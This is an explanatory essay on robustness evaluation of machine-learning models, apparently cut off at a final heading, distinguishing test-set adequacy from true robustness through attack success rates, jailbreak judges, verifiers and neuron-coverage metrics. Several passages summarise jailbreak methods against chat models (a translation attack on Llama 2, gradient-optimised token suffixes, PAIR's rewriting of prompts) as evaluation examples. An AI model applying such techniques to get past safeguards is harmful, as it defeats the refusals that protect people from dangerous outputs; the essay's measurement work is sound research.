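# Test-Set Adequacy and Model Robustness: Two Things a Robustness Evaluation Measures

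## What a robustness score is computed from

A robustness evaluation tests how well a machine learning model keeps working when its inputs change. An image classifier may recognise an animal in a clear photograph but get it wrong when the photograph is noisy or someone has deliberately altered the pixels. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request but comply when it is reworded. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 draft of the standard ISO/IEC 25059, which defines an AI system's robustness as the degree to which it maintains its performance under any circumstances. Because no test can cover every circumstance, evaluators choose some changes, run the model on the changed inputs and report the share of failures or of correct answers.

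A robustness score is a percentage that depends on both model robustness and test-set adequacy. Model robustness is how far the model keeps giving correct or acceptable outputs when its inputs change in stated ways. Test-set adequacy is how well the test inputs, together with the procedure that produces them, support a claim about robustness.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation needs a model, some starting inputs, a set of allowed changes to those inputs, a source of changed inputs, and a rule that decides whether the model has failed. The source may be an attack, which is a procedure that searches the allowed changes for one that makes the model fail, or a fixed collection of inputs altered in advance. The table lists these parts for an image classifier and a language model.

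| Part | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | WideResNet-70-16, a large network | Llama 2-7B, a chat model with public weights |
| Starting inputs | Photographs from CIFAR-10, each with one of ten labels | 50 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench |
| Allowed changes | Any change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255 | Translations of the request, with no exact limit |
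| Attack | AutoAttack, four search procedures in a row | Translation into four languages, with the best of four answers counting |
| Failure rule | The predicted label differs from the true label | A judge marks the answer as a success for the attacker |

The image example comes from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for classifiers that are meant to withstand hostile changes. Researchers settled on the limit of 8 steps out of 255 because they judged that a picture of a cat should still be a picture of a cat after so small a change, so the limit already includes a judgement about correctness. AutoAttack runs four procedures in order, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. In a 2021 version of the leaderboard, the top network classified 92.23% of unaltered pictures correctly and 66.58% under AutoAttack. The network's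 developers added one more attack in their own evaluation and got 66.56%. That is a difference of two pictures out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set, and it came from changing only the search, not the network.

The failure rule tends to cause more trouble with language models, because there is no label to determine whether a paragraph of text counts as a failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of judging whether a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, had succeeded. The first was a list of refusal phrases, and any answer without one counted as a success for the attacker. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences between answers. The third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored whether the answer refused, how specific it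 was and how convincing it was. On Llama 2, the translation attack succeeded on 46 of 50 requests according to the phrase list, 25 according to the classifier and 1 according to Qwen3.

A reply that only translates the request back into English contains no refusal, so it passes the phrase list even though it doesn't help anyone do harm. The three procedures also differed in how they chose among the four translated answers, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment is small and Nguyen and colleagues claim no statistical significance, but a spread from 2% to 92% for one model and one attack is hard to attribute to chance.

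The choice of starting inputs also limits what a score can mean. *SafeClawBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that operate software tools, has 600 invented cases, 100 for each of six types of attack. Each case includes a scenario, a user prompt, a target harm, a success condition and a description of safe behaviour. The paper presents the set as a stress test for comparing models, not as a sample that reflects how often attacks occur. A model that fails on a tenth of the cases will not necessarily fail on a tenth of real attacks, let alone a tenth of its real tasks.

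### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test items on which the model stays correct under the changes tried. The true robust accuracy refers to all allowed changes. For a classifier $f$, test items $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and a set $\Delta$ of allowed changes, it is

$$\text{true robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{for every } \delta \in \Delta\right].$$

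The bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so a single harmful change gives the item a 0. In general nobody can compute this number exactly. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer under the usual limits on pixel changes, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Evaluators therefore replace "every change in $\Delta$" with "every change that the attack tried". If $\Delta$ contains a harmful change but the attack tried none, the item still counts as correct and is a missed failure.

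Attack success rate looks at the same events from the attacker's side: it is the share of attempts judged to have made the model fail. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a test framework for language models, write it as

$$\text{ASR}(y,g,f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\left(f_T(x_i),\,y\right).$$

Here $g$ is the attack, which produces the prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to elicit a harmful behaviour $y$. The model $f$ answers each prompt with $T$ tokens (pieces of words), and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Every symbol on the right-hand side represents a choice somebody made, so the score depends on more than the model. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the classifier is a list of phrases, changing $T$ alone can change the rate by up to 30%, and earlier papers had not agreed on a value for $T$.

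The classifier $c$ is also only a stand-in. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge used in an experiment from its designers' criteria for success, for instance an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks a company's policy. Experimenters want to draw conclusions about the expert's ruling but have only the judge's output.

Attack success rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy if items the model got wrong before the attack count as successes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that papers differ on whether to count them. For the network with 92.23% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 66.58% under AutoAttack, the attack success rate is 33.4% if every wrong answer counts. If only the pictures it first classified correctly count, AutoAttack caused it to misclassify 25.65 out of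 every 92.23, and the rate is 27.8%.

### Kinds of change and kinds of access

Adversarial perturbations are alterations that somebody has searched for because they make the model fail. Common corruptions arise without an attacker. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of altered photographs, has fifteen of them, which *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) groups into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Natural shifts are differences between real collections of data, such as photographs of shop fronts from another country or year, or drawings of objects that appeared only in photographs in the training data. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that robustness to synthetic alterations was at most a weak predictor of robustness to the natural shifts then available, so a score for one kind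 of change should not be used to judge robustness to another.

Evaluators usually average accuracy over all types and strengths of corruption, but count only the worst case for hostile changes. Suppose a model classifies a picture correctly under 999 of 1,000 possible changes. The picture contributes 0.999 to an average but nothing to true robust accuracy. Random sampling is a poor way to find that one change, and it is much worse when failures are rarer. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack can do far better because it uses what it learns from the model to choose what to try next.

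How much an attacker can learn about a model depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, which are the numbers set during training. An attacker in a black-box attack has none of this knowledge, and may also be limited to a certain number of queries or see only the predicted label.

White-box access lets an attacker compute the gradient of the model's error, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the error. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, the simplest attack of this type, moves every pixel once, by the same small amount, in the direction that raises the error. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses it as one of three attacks. On language models, the Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack adds a string of tokens to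 the request and uses gradients to improve the string step by step. PAIR needs only the model's replies, which a second language model reads in order to rewrite the prompt.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits can replace the picture. They also hold that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the reverse. That holds for robustness itself, but a particular white-box attack can fail where a black-box attack succeeds, and AutoAttack includes one black-box procedure alongside its gradient-based ones.

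### Test adequacy in software engineering

Software engineers had to judge tests long before anyone attacked a neural network. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) describes a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a negligible fraction, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He proposed reasoning about the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a closed box.

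Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a properly structured test can show the absence of errors if it meets two conditions. Zhu, Hall and May (1997), in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, restate these conditions as follows: all test sets that satisfy the chosen criterion must give the same verdict on the program, and for every error, at least one of those test sets must be able to reveal it. Other researchers soon showed that no computable criterion guarantees both. Researchers continued to study what makes a test thorough, but turned to practical approximations. Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, defines a test data adequacy criterion as a set of rules for determining whether sufficient testing has taken place.

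The most familiar criteria count parts of the program. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests execute, and branch coverage is the share of branches at the program's decision points that they follow. Suppose a shop's program should waive postage on orders of 50 euros or more, but the programmer has written "more than 50". Tests with orders of 20 and 80 euros both pass and reach 100% branch coverage, yet the program still charges postage on an order of exactly 50. A test with the order of 20 alone also passes, at 50% coverage.

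In both tests, the coverage figure is the same whether the outputs are right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues say more generally that measuring adequacy does not depend on the result of checking the outputs. Software testing therefore measures how thorough a test is separately from judging whether the program is correct, though Zhu and colleagues add that the exact relationship between the two remains unclear.

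Machine learning researchers borrowed this approach, on the assumption, as Dong and colleagues put it, that a network with higher coverage is more likely to be robust. The analogy is imperfect because an adequacy criterion in software uses the program, the tests and a specification of what the program should do, and a trained network has no written specification. Developers train on labelled examples largely because nobody can write down the rule that determines, for example, which arrays of pixels show a cat. The set of allowed changes provides a small part of a specification, since it requires the label to stay the same near each known example, but it doesn't cover inputs further away.

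A branch in the postage program exists because a programmer distinguished two cases, so a test that follows it tries one of those cases. But a unit in a network computes a weighted sum with weights learned in training, and it need not correspond to any case a person had in mind. Ordinary code coverage is almost useless for testing a network, because a single photograph can run every line of a typical classifier's code. A programmer repairs a program by fixing the faulty line, but a developer repairs a network by retraining it on the inputs that broke it, which may change its behaviour on other inputs.

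An evaluator often has a failure count for a network but no trustworthy measure of how thorough the test was. If the count is low, the model may be robust, or the test may have been too weak to find its failures. Nguyen and colleagues also put their 50 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, all three judges recorded zero failures. The researchers then sampled 100 answers to each of the same requests at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is), and the Qwen3 judge recorded at least one failure for 25 of the 50 requests. That number may be too high, because some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, and judging 100 answers per request gives more chances for error. But the model and the requests had not changed, and the original zero could not show whether the model was safe or had too few chances to fail.

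## Adequacy and robustness defined, and why one score cannot show both

To tell a robust model from a weak test, one needs a definition of robustness that has no test in it. True robust accuracy, as a share of $n$ test items, comes close, but it covers only the items that somebody put into the test. Developers usually want to know about inputs that nobody has collected yet, so the general definition replaces the share with a probability. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come from. Then

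$$R(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{for every } \delta\in\Delta\right].$$

$R(f)$ is the probability that the model answers a randomly drawn input correctly under every allowed change to it. $R_n(f)$ is the share of the $n$ test items that the model answers correctly under every allowed change. Both quantities depend on the allowed changes and on where the inputs come from, but not on the attack, the query limit or the judge.

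Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define nearly the same quantity in terms of failure. Their adversarial risk is the expected loss at the worst allowed change to each input, which equals $1-R(f)$ if the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Papers instead report a surrogate, the loss at whichever changed input a particular attack returns. Average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of ordinary risk, but the surrogate is biased downwards because an attack can miss the worst change and can never exceed its loss. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the surrogate and the adversarial risk the model's obscurity to that attack.

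### Adequacy as a relation

Even in ordinary software testing, a test set's adequacy depends on the program and its specification. Zhu and colleagues define an adequacy measure as a function $C(p,s,t)$ that takes a program, a specification and a test set and returns a number from 0 to 1. They also distinguish an estimate of dependability, such as a reliability figure, from the confidence one may have in that estimate, and adequacy contributes to the confidence.

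In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) argue that this scheme leaves out the oracle, the rule that decides whether a run has passed. They call an oracle complete if it passes every correct run, and sound if every run it passes is correct. If 1.3334 is accurate enough for the application, an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ is incomplete because it rejects a correct run. An oracle that checks only some of the outputs is usually unsound. They conclude that researchers can compare two coverage criteria only if the oracle stays the same. In later slides, Heimdahl (2015) gives a "complete adequacy criterion" that covers the program, the specification, the set of tests and the oracle together.

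In a robustness evaluation, the test has to include the starting inputs, the procedure that changes them and the rule for what counts as a failure. Such a test is adequate for a claim about a class of models if, for any model in the class, the result would differ depending on whether the claim is true, within a stated margin of error. Zhu and colleagues define adequacy for a single program, but the definition here covers a class because people use the same evaluation suite on many models, including models built after the suite. Uesato and colleagues ask much the same question in a form that evaluators can often consider before running anything: if the model did have harmful inputs, would the evaluation detect them?

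The definition includes the claim because different claims require different things of a test. One genuine failure is enough to show that a model can fail. A test can show that true robust accuracy on the items is at most 75% if the failures it found are genuine, however many others it missed. Showing that it is at least 75% requires a limit on how many failures the test missed. Showing that one model is more robust than another has a different requirement, which the arithmetic below explains.

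### What a score adds up to

Take one test item. Let $t=1$ if the model stays correct under every allowed change to it, and $t=0$ otherwise. Let $o=1$ if the test counts the item as correct, and $o=0$ if it counts a failure. When the count is right, $o-t=0$. For a missed failure $o-t=1$, and for a false failure, where the model was in fact robust on the item, $o-t=-1$. Adding up over all $n$ items and dividing by $n$ gives

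$$\hat R_n(f) = R_n(f) + \frac{m}{n} - \frac{w}{n},$$

where $\hat R_n(f)$ is the observed robust accuracy, $m$ the number of missed failures and $w$ the number of false failures. To get from the items to the inputs the developer cares about, add the error from sampling:

$$\hat R_n(f) = R(f) + \big[R_n(f)-R(f)\big] + \frac{m}{n} - \frac{w}{n}.$$

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any test. A score can therefore be right by accident, since the errors cancel out if a test misses 100 real failures and reports 100 false ones.

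For small networks, researchers can sometimes determine every term for the test items. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) translates a network and its allowed changes into linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Given enough time, a solver either finds an allowed change that causes an error or proves that none exists. A method that can do this is called a complete verifier. An incomplete verifier checks a larger, simpler set of outputs than the network can produce, which is faster but leaves some inputs undecided.

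One of their networks classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and each pixel may change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps, found failures on 39.22% of the test items. The true figure was 48.98%, and the best earlier incomplete verifier could only guarantee that it was at most 62.49%. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore 51.02%, but the attack gives 60.78%, and counting every item without a proof of robustness as a failure gives 37.51%. With 10,000 test items, the attack misses 976 failures, and counting unproven items as failures adds 1,351 false ones. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) warns of this second error, which makes the measured robust accuracy too low.

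Sampling error shrinks as more items are drawn. If the true robust accuracy is 40% and an evaluator draws 1,000 items at random, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4\times0.6/1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points, so robust accuracy on the sample will be within about 3 points of the true value in 95% of such draws. A hundred times as many items would cut that margin to a tenth. But drawing more items in the same way, and attacking them in the same way, does not reduce the share of missed or false failures.

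### Two models and two tests

In an invented example with 1,000 items and no false failures, model F truly fails on 600 items and model G on 400, so G is more robust by 20 percentage points.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| True robust accuracy on the items | 40% | 60% |
| Test 1: failures found | 250 | 300 |
| Test 1: failures missed | 350 | 100 |
| Test 1: observed robust accuracy | 75% | 70% |
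| Test 2: failures found | 580 | 390 |
| Test 2: failures missed | 20 | 10 |
| Test 2: observed robust accuracy | 42% | 61% |

Subtracting the identity for G from the identity for F gives

$$\hat R_n(F)-\hat R_n(G) = R_n(F)-R_n(G)+\frac{m_F-m_G}{n}.$$

F's true score is 20 points below G's. In Test 1, missed failures raise F's score by 25 points relative to G's, so F comes out 5 points ahead. In Test 2 they raise it by only 1 point, so F comes out 19 points behind. Test 1 reverses the ranking because it misses far more of F's failures than of G's. A test that missed 200 failures of each model would report 60% for F and 80% for G. Both scores would be 20 points too high, but the gap between them would be correct.

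An evaluator who has only the scores can conclude much less than one who has the whole table. Chouldechova and colleagues separate three kinds of claim that people make from attack success rates. A descriptive claim reports the outcomes of the attempts actually run, an inferential claim generalises to a wider population, and an evaluative claim calls one system safer or one attack better. "Test 1 broke F on 250 items and G on 300" is descriptive. Because the example has no false failures, these results also show that true robust accuracy on these items is at most 75% for F and 70% for G, but they don't show that F is more robust.

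A significance test would not have caught the mistake. If the two models' failures are independent of each other, the standard error of F's 5-point lead is about 2 points, so the lead is significant at the usual 5% level. That result would be correct for Test 1, since G would probably keep failing more often than F on new Test 1 items. With 100,000 items the lead would stay near 5 points and the margin around it would shrink to about 0.4 points, but F would still be the less robust model. Chouldechova and colleagues make the general point that sampling variation concerns a measurement's reliability, and that a small sampling error does not show whether the measurement is valid.

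Test 2 happens to rank the models correctly, but its scores alone do not establish the ranking either. They show only that F is robust on at most 42% of the items and G on at most 61%, so G could be less robust than F, or even at zero. G is more robust than F only if the test missed fewer than 190 more failures of G than of F, and the evaluator would need some reason to believe that it did.

Running both tests on the same items reveals that Test 1 missed some failures. Test 2 found 580 failures of F, so Test 1 must have missed at least 330 of them, and by the same reasoning at least 90 of G's. The evaluator now knows that the 5-point lead cannot be trusted, but still doesn't know the true figures. The evaluator can detect failures that Test 2 missed only if Test 1, or some third test, makes a model fail on items it passed under Test 2.

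Adding models and tests does not solve the problem, because each new score brings its own unknown number of missed failures. One model and one test give one score, which depends on two unknowns, the true robust accuracy and the number of missed failures. Two models and two tests give four scores but six unknowns, because each model has one true accuracy and each pairing has its own count of misses. With $k$ models and $r$ tests there are $kr$ scores and $k+kr$ unknowns, so there are always $k$ more unknowns than scores. More models and tests do narrow the possibilities and expose contradictions. Determining the unknowns also requires either outside knowledge of the true values, for instance from a complete verifier, or an assumption about how the misses are related, as in item response models, which give each item one difficulty for all models.

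The problem in Test 1 also occurs in real evaluations, although less dramatically. With each MNIST pixel allowed to move by 0.1, PGD found failures on 4.10% of the items for one of Tjeng and colleagues' networks and on 4.11% for another, a difference of one picture in 10,000. The second network's exact failure rate is 4.38%. The solver ran out of time on some items for the first, so its rate is known only to be between 4.21% and 7.21%. The network that looked better by one picture may therefore be better by 17 or worse by 283. At a limit of 0.3, the larger of two networks with the same kind of training led by 3.00 percentage points under attack. Its true lead was between 1.60 and 1.67 points, so nearly half of the measured lead arose because the attack missed more of the larger network's failures.

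Such errors can affect what people build. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (2022) describes how to choose networks for an ensemble, a group that decides together, so that they don't all make the same mistakes. Its strongest gradient attack found 27,703 counterexamples, while verification found 49,978. When the method relies on the attack, it can miss mistakes that the networks share, and in some cases it selects a worse ensemble.

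### Metrics for the data and metrics for the model

Some evaluation frameworks already grade the test data separately from the model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) divides 23 metrics for image classifiers into data-oriented and model-oriented ones, although its overview lists 24, six for the data and 18 for the model. The framework grades the data because evaluators judge robustness from a set of altered examples, so the quality of those examples is critical to the result.

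| Group | Metrics | What they compute |
|---|---|---|
| Data: neuron coverage | k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage | Share of listed activation ranges that the test inputs reach |
| Data: imperceptibility | Average distortion, structural similarity, perturbation sensitivity distance | How visible the successful changes are |
| Model: behaviour under attack | Accuracy under white-box and black-box attacks, confidence in the wrong and the true class | How often, and how decisively, attacks succeed |
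| Model: behaviour under corruption | Mean corruption error, flip rate | Errors under noise or blur, and changes of label between successive frames |
| Model: effect of a defence | Accuracy variance, shares of items repaired and newly broken | What changes when developers add the defence |
| Model: structure | Empirical boundary distance, noise insensitivity, neuron sensitivity, neuron uncertainty | How far inputs lie from a change of label, and how strongly internal values react |

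The two groups of data metrics correspond roughly to the two errors in the identity. Neuron coverage gives a rough indication of whether the test misses failures. Imperceptibility is relevant to false failures, because a clearly visible change may have altered what the picture shows, making the old label wrong. But neither group measures how many failures are missed or false, so a test set with good values on both could still miss many failures and produce many false ones.

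Some of the data metrics also depend on the model, and most of the model metrics depend on the attack. Guo and colleagues compute most of the model metrics by running an attack, so the same network would score better against a weaker one. The imperceptibility metrics, which are classed as data metrics, average over successful attacks only, and which attacks succeed depends on the network. With PGD on CIFAR-10 images under a limit on the change to each pixel, perturbation sensitivity distance was 59.1 for an undefended network and 153.8 for the same architecture after adversarial training, that is, training on attacked examples. Guo and colleagues also list boundary and strong activation coverage as properties of the test data, but then take high values as a sign that the model meets many unexpected inputs and handles them badly. A high value could therefore reflect either a thorough test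 or a fragile model, which is the original ambiguity. The taxonomy is still useful as a list of what evaluators want to describe, but it does not show what each number depends on.

Researchers are still developing ways to grade a test set separately from the model. *TEASMA* (2023) assesses a test set before anyone labels it, to decide whether high accuracy on it would be trustworthy. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026) note in *ADEPT* that good performance on a test set guarantees neither accuracy nor robustness on new inputs. Their software puts the main adequacy metrics for neural networks under one interface, because the existing research code is scattered and hard to run. Easier access to these metrics does not show which of them are reliable.

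### Three awkward test sets

Suppose every model fails every item. Observed robust accuracy is then zero and there are no missed failures, so the identity reduces to $R_n(f)=w/n$. True robust accuracy on the items is the share of false failures, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. If all the labels are wrong, even a perfect model scores zero. If the labels are right and the changes are within the limits, the set is adequate for the claim that no model tried so far withstands these changes, which may be worth knowing. In both cases the set cannot distinguish among the models, because they all score zero. Checking a sample of the failures by hand would show which case holds, but collecting more scores would not.

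In the opposite case, every model passes the set, so there are no false failures and $R_n(f)=1-m/n$. This can happen because the test leaves every picture unaltered and the classifiers are accurate, or because the attack is excellent and the models are truly robust. A natural check is to add a model known to be fragile. If it also passes, the test is too weak to support a claim of robustness. If it fails, the test can at least detect that kind of weakness.

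The hardest case is a test set made from one model's own errors. If the 250 altered inputs that made model F fail in Test 1 become a fixed test, F scores 0% on it. Every failure is genuine and none are missing, so $\hat R_n(F)=R_n(F)=0$. Yet F is 40% robust on the original 1,000 items. The error is in the sampling term, because the fixed test includes only inputs on which F had failed.

Model G's score on this set is misleading for another reason. Each item contains one change that made F fail, and G may withstand that change but fail under another. Uesato and colleagues warn that inputs transferred from one model to another succeed only to the extent that the two models are similar. They describe a network that lost almost no accuracy on transferred inputs although its true robust accuracy was 0%. So the set overstates G's robustness and is a poor basis for comparing F with G. It is still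 a good test of whether a repaired version of F makes the same mistakes as before.

### The objection that adequacy depends on the model

A test can be adequate for one model and inadequate for another, so one might doubt that adequacy and robustness are separate properties. Test 1 found 75% of G's failures but only 42% of F's. *Cascading Robustness Verification* reports a similar problem with verifiers: some approximations are loose on networks that weren't trained with them in mind, so a network can look robust or fragile depending on how well its training matches the verifier. Most of the metrics that Kao and colleagues collect take the model under test as an input. A developer can also cause missed failures without changing the test, for example by adding a component that makes the gradients useless to an attacker. On this view, "the test is weak against F" and "F is hard to break with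 this test" describe the same fact, and the second sounds a lot like robustness.

A test set's adequacy does depend on the model, as the objection says, but adequacy and robustness are still different properties. A thermometer whose scale stops at 50 °C is adequate for a living room but useless in an oven, and changing the thermometer does not cool the oven. Likewise, the definition of $R_n(f)$ includes no attack, so replacing Test 1 with Test 2 reduces the missed failures of F from 350 to 20 but leaves its true robust accuracy at 40%. In a real example, Tjeng and colleagues' network received three different scores with the same weights.

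Resistance to one particular attack counts as robustness if the claim is only about attackers limited to that attack. A company might reasonably care about outsiders who can send a hundred queries and see only the labels. If the claim covers only those outsiders, a harmful input that none of them could find does not count against it. Uesato and colleagues accept that defences had made progress against attackers without access to the model, but argue that much of the reported progress against attackers with full access was illusory. It is a mistake to test against a limited attacker and then claim robustness to every allowed change.

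The objection does show that a test set's adequacy depends on the model being tested. A metric that ignored the model would have to give Test 1 the same grade for F as for G, although Test 1 misses 350 of F's failures and 100 of G's. Evidence that a suite works on last year's models therefore may not hold for a model with a new kind of defence, and someone has to check the suite again. Keeping the test fixed is also not enough to make scores comparable over time. If developers retrain F and its score on Test 1 rises from 75% to 80%, F may now withstand 50 more items, or it may fail on exactly as many as before while the attack misses 50 more of those failures.

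## Neuron coverage: what it measures and what it predicts

An evaluator can rarely count the failures that a test missed, so some researchers have looked inside the network for evidence that the test was thorough. The best-known measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons (its internal units) that at least one test input activates above a chosen level. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) traces it to DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) describes how DeepXplore alters pictures, for instance by adding black rectangles, to activate more neurons and to make several networks with the same task disagree. If the networks disagree about a picture, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to label the picture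 by hand.

### Four ways to count

For a network with a set of neurons $N$, a test set $T$ and a threshold $t$, neuron coverage is

$$\mathrm{NC}(T,t)=\frac{\left|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}\right|}{|N|}.$$

Here $\mathrm{out}(n,x)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) rescales the outputs in each layer to run from 0 to 1. In its six-neuron example, four neurons have outputs above 0 and one has an output above 0.75, so coverage is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

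Coverage depends heavily on the threshold in real networks too, so a coverage figure means very little unless the threshold is given. Across eight networks tested on unaltered pictures, Harel-Canada and colleagues measured an average coverage of 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75.

Neuron coverage only records whether a neuron passed one level. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, also uses the training data. For each neuron $n$, the lowest and highest outputs on the training data give a normal range from $\mathrm{low}_n$ to $\mathrm{high}_n$. Three of its metrics count where the test inputs fall in relation to that range:

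- **k-multisection coverage** divides each neuron's normal range into $k$ equal sections and gives the share of all $k|N|$ sections that the test inputs reach. Guo and colleagues use 100 sections per neuron, and Yan and colleagues use 10.
- **Boundary coverage** looks outside the normal range. Each neuron has one region below $\mathrm{low}_n$ and one above $\mathrm{high}_n$, and the metric is the share of these $2|N|$ regions that the test inputs reach.
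- **Strong activation coverage** is the share of neurons that some test input pushes above $\mathrm{high}_n$.

Suppose two models, A and B, each have two neurons. All four neurons had outputs from 0 to 4 on the training data, and $k=4$, so the sections are 0 to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4. An evaluator gives both models the same three pictures.

| | Model A, neuron 1 | Model A, neuron 2 | Model B, neuron 1 | Model B, neuron 2 |
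|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Picture 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Picture 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Sections reached | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The pictures reach 5 of 8 sections in model A and 3 of 8 in model B, so k-multisection coverage is 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. On a fourth picture, neuron 1 has an output of 4.6 in model A and 3.2 in model B, and neuron 2 has an output of 0.5 in both. Adding this picture leaves k-multisection coverage in A at 62.5% because 4.6 lies outside the normal range, but boundary coverage rises from 0 to 25% and strong activation coverage from 0 to 50%. In B, the picture reaches a new section, so k-multisection coverage rises to 50%, while the other two metrics stay at 0.

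As with branch coverage, calculating neuron coverage doesn't use the model's answers. Coverage depends on both the test set and the model, so a claim that "this test set has 62.5% coverage" is incomplete without the model's name.

The same thing happens with real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues drew sets of 100 handwritten digits, ten of each, and measured neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.2. Coverage was 61.2% in a network with 478 neurons, 16.8% in a deeper network of the same type, and 12.7% and 23.9% in two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The highest figure is almost five times the lowest, although the sets were the same size and came from the same collection.

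Coverage can differ between two networks that give identical answers to every possible input. For example, a layer might have four ReLU neurons, each of which outputs its weighted sum, or 0 if the sum is negative. If their outputs on one picture are 0, 3, 4 and 10, rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 1. Three of the four exceed a threshold of 0.2, so coverage is 75%. Multiplying the fourth neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the next layer's weighted sums unchanged, so the network's answers and robustness stay the same. But the fourth neuron now outputs 100, the rescaled values become 0, 0.03, 0.04 and 1, and coverage drops to 25%.

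### Boundary coverage as a verdict on the model

High boundary coverage means that a test set pushed many neurons' outputs outside their training range. One has to check the model's answers to know whether it handled those inputs well, so Guo and colleagues go beyond the metric's definition when they take high boundary coverage as a sign that a model handles unexpected inputs badly.

Their own results show how far this interpretation holds. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured boundary coverage on an undefended network and four versions of it, each trained with a different robust training method (PAT, TRADES, ALP or AWP). The table compares coverage with accuracy under PGD, with a limit on the change to each pixel, and under NAttack, a black-box attack.

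| Network | Accuracy under PGD | Boundary coverage under PGD | Accuracy under NAttack | Boundary coverage under NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 27.8% | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| PAT | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.8% | 7.1% |
| TRADES | 36.7% | 7.4% | 36.7% | 7.4% |
| ALP | 39.8% | 6.8% | 38.4% | 6.9% |
| AWP | 55.5% | 6.2% | 52.1% | 6.2% |

The interpretation seems to hold under PGD, where the network with by far the highest coverage is also the weakest, but it fails under NAttack. That attack also reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero, but the network's boundary coverage was only 6.9%, slightly below that of the PAT network, which stayed correct on over a third of the pictures. An attack can evidently make a network fail on every picture without pushing many neurons outside their normal ranges. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, high boundary coverage under PGD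 accompanied low accuracy more consistently, so the relation between coverage and accuracy depends on the attack and the data.

The cause of the gap between 27.8% and 6.2% is also unclear. Guo and colleagues do not say whether they made new attacked pictures for each network. They probably did, because a white-box attack normally uses the gradients of the network it targets. If so, both the network and the test set changed, and nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run both networks on both sets of pictures.

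### One test set, many models

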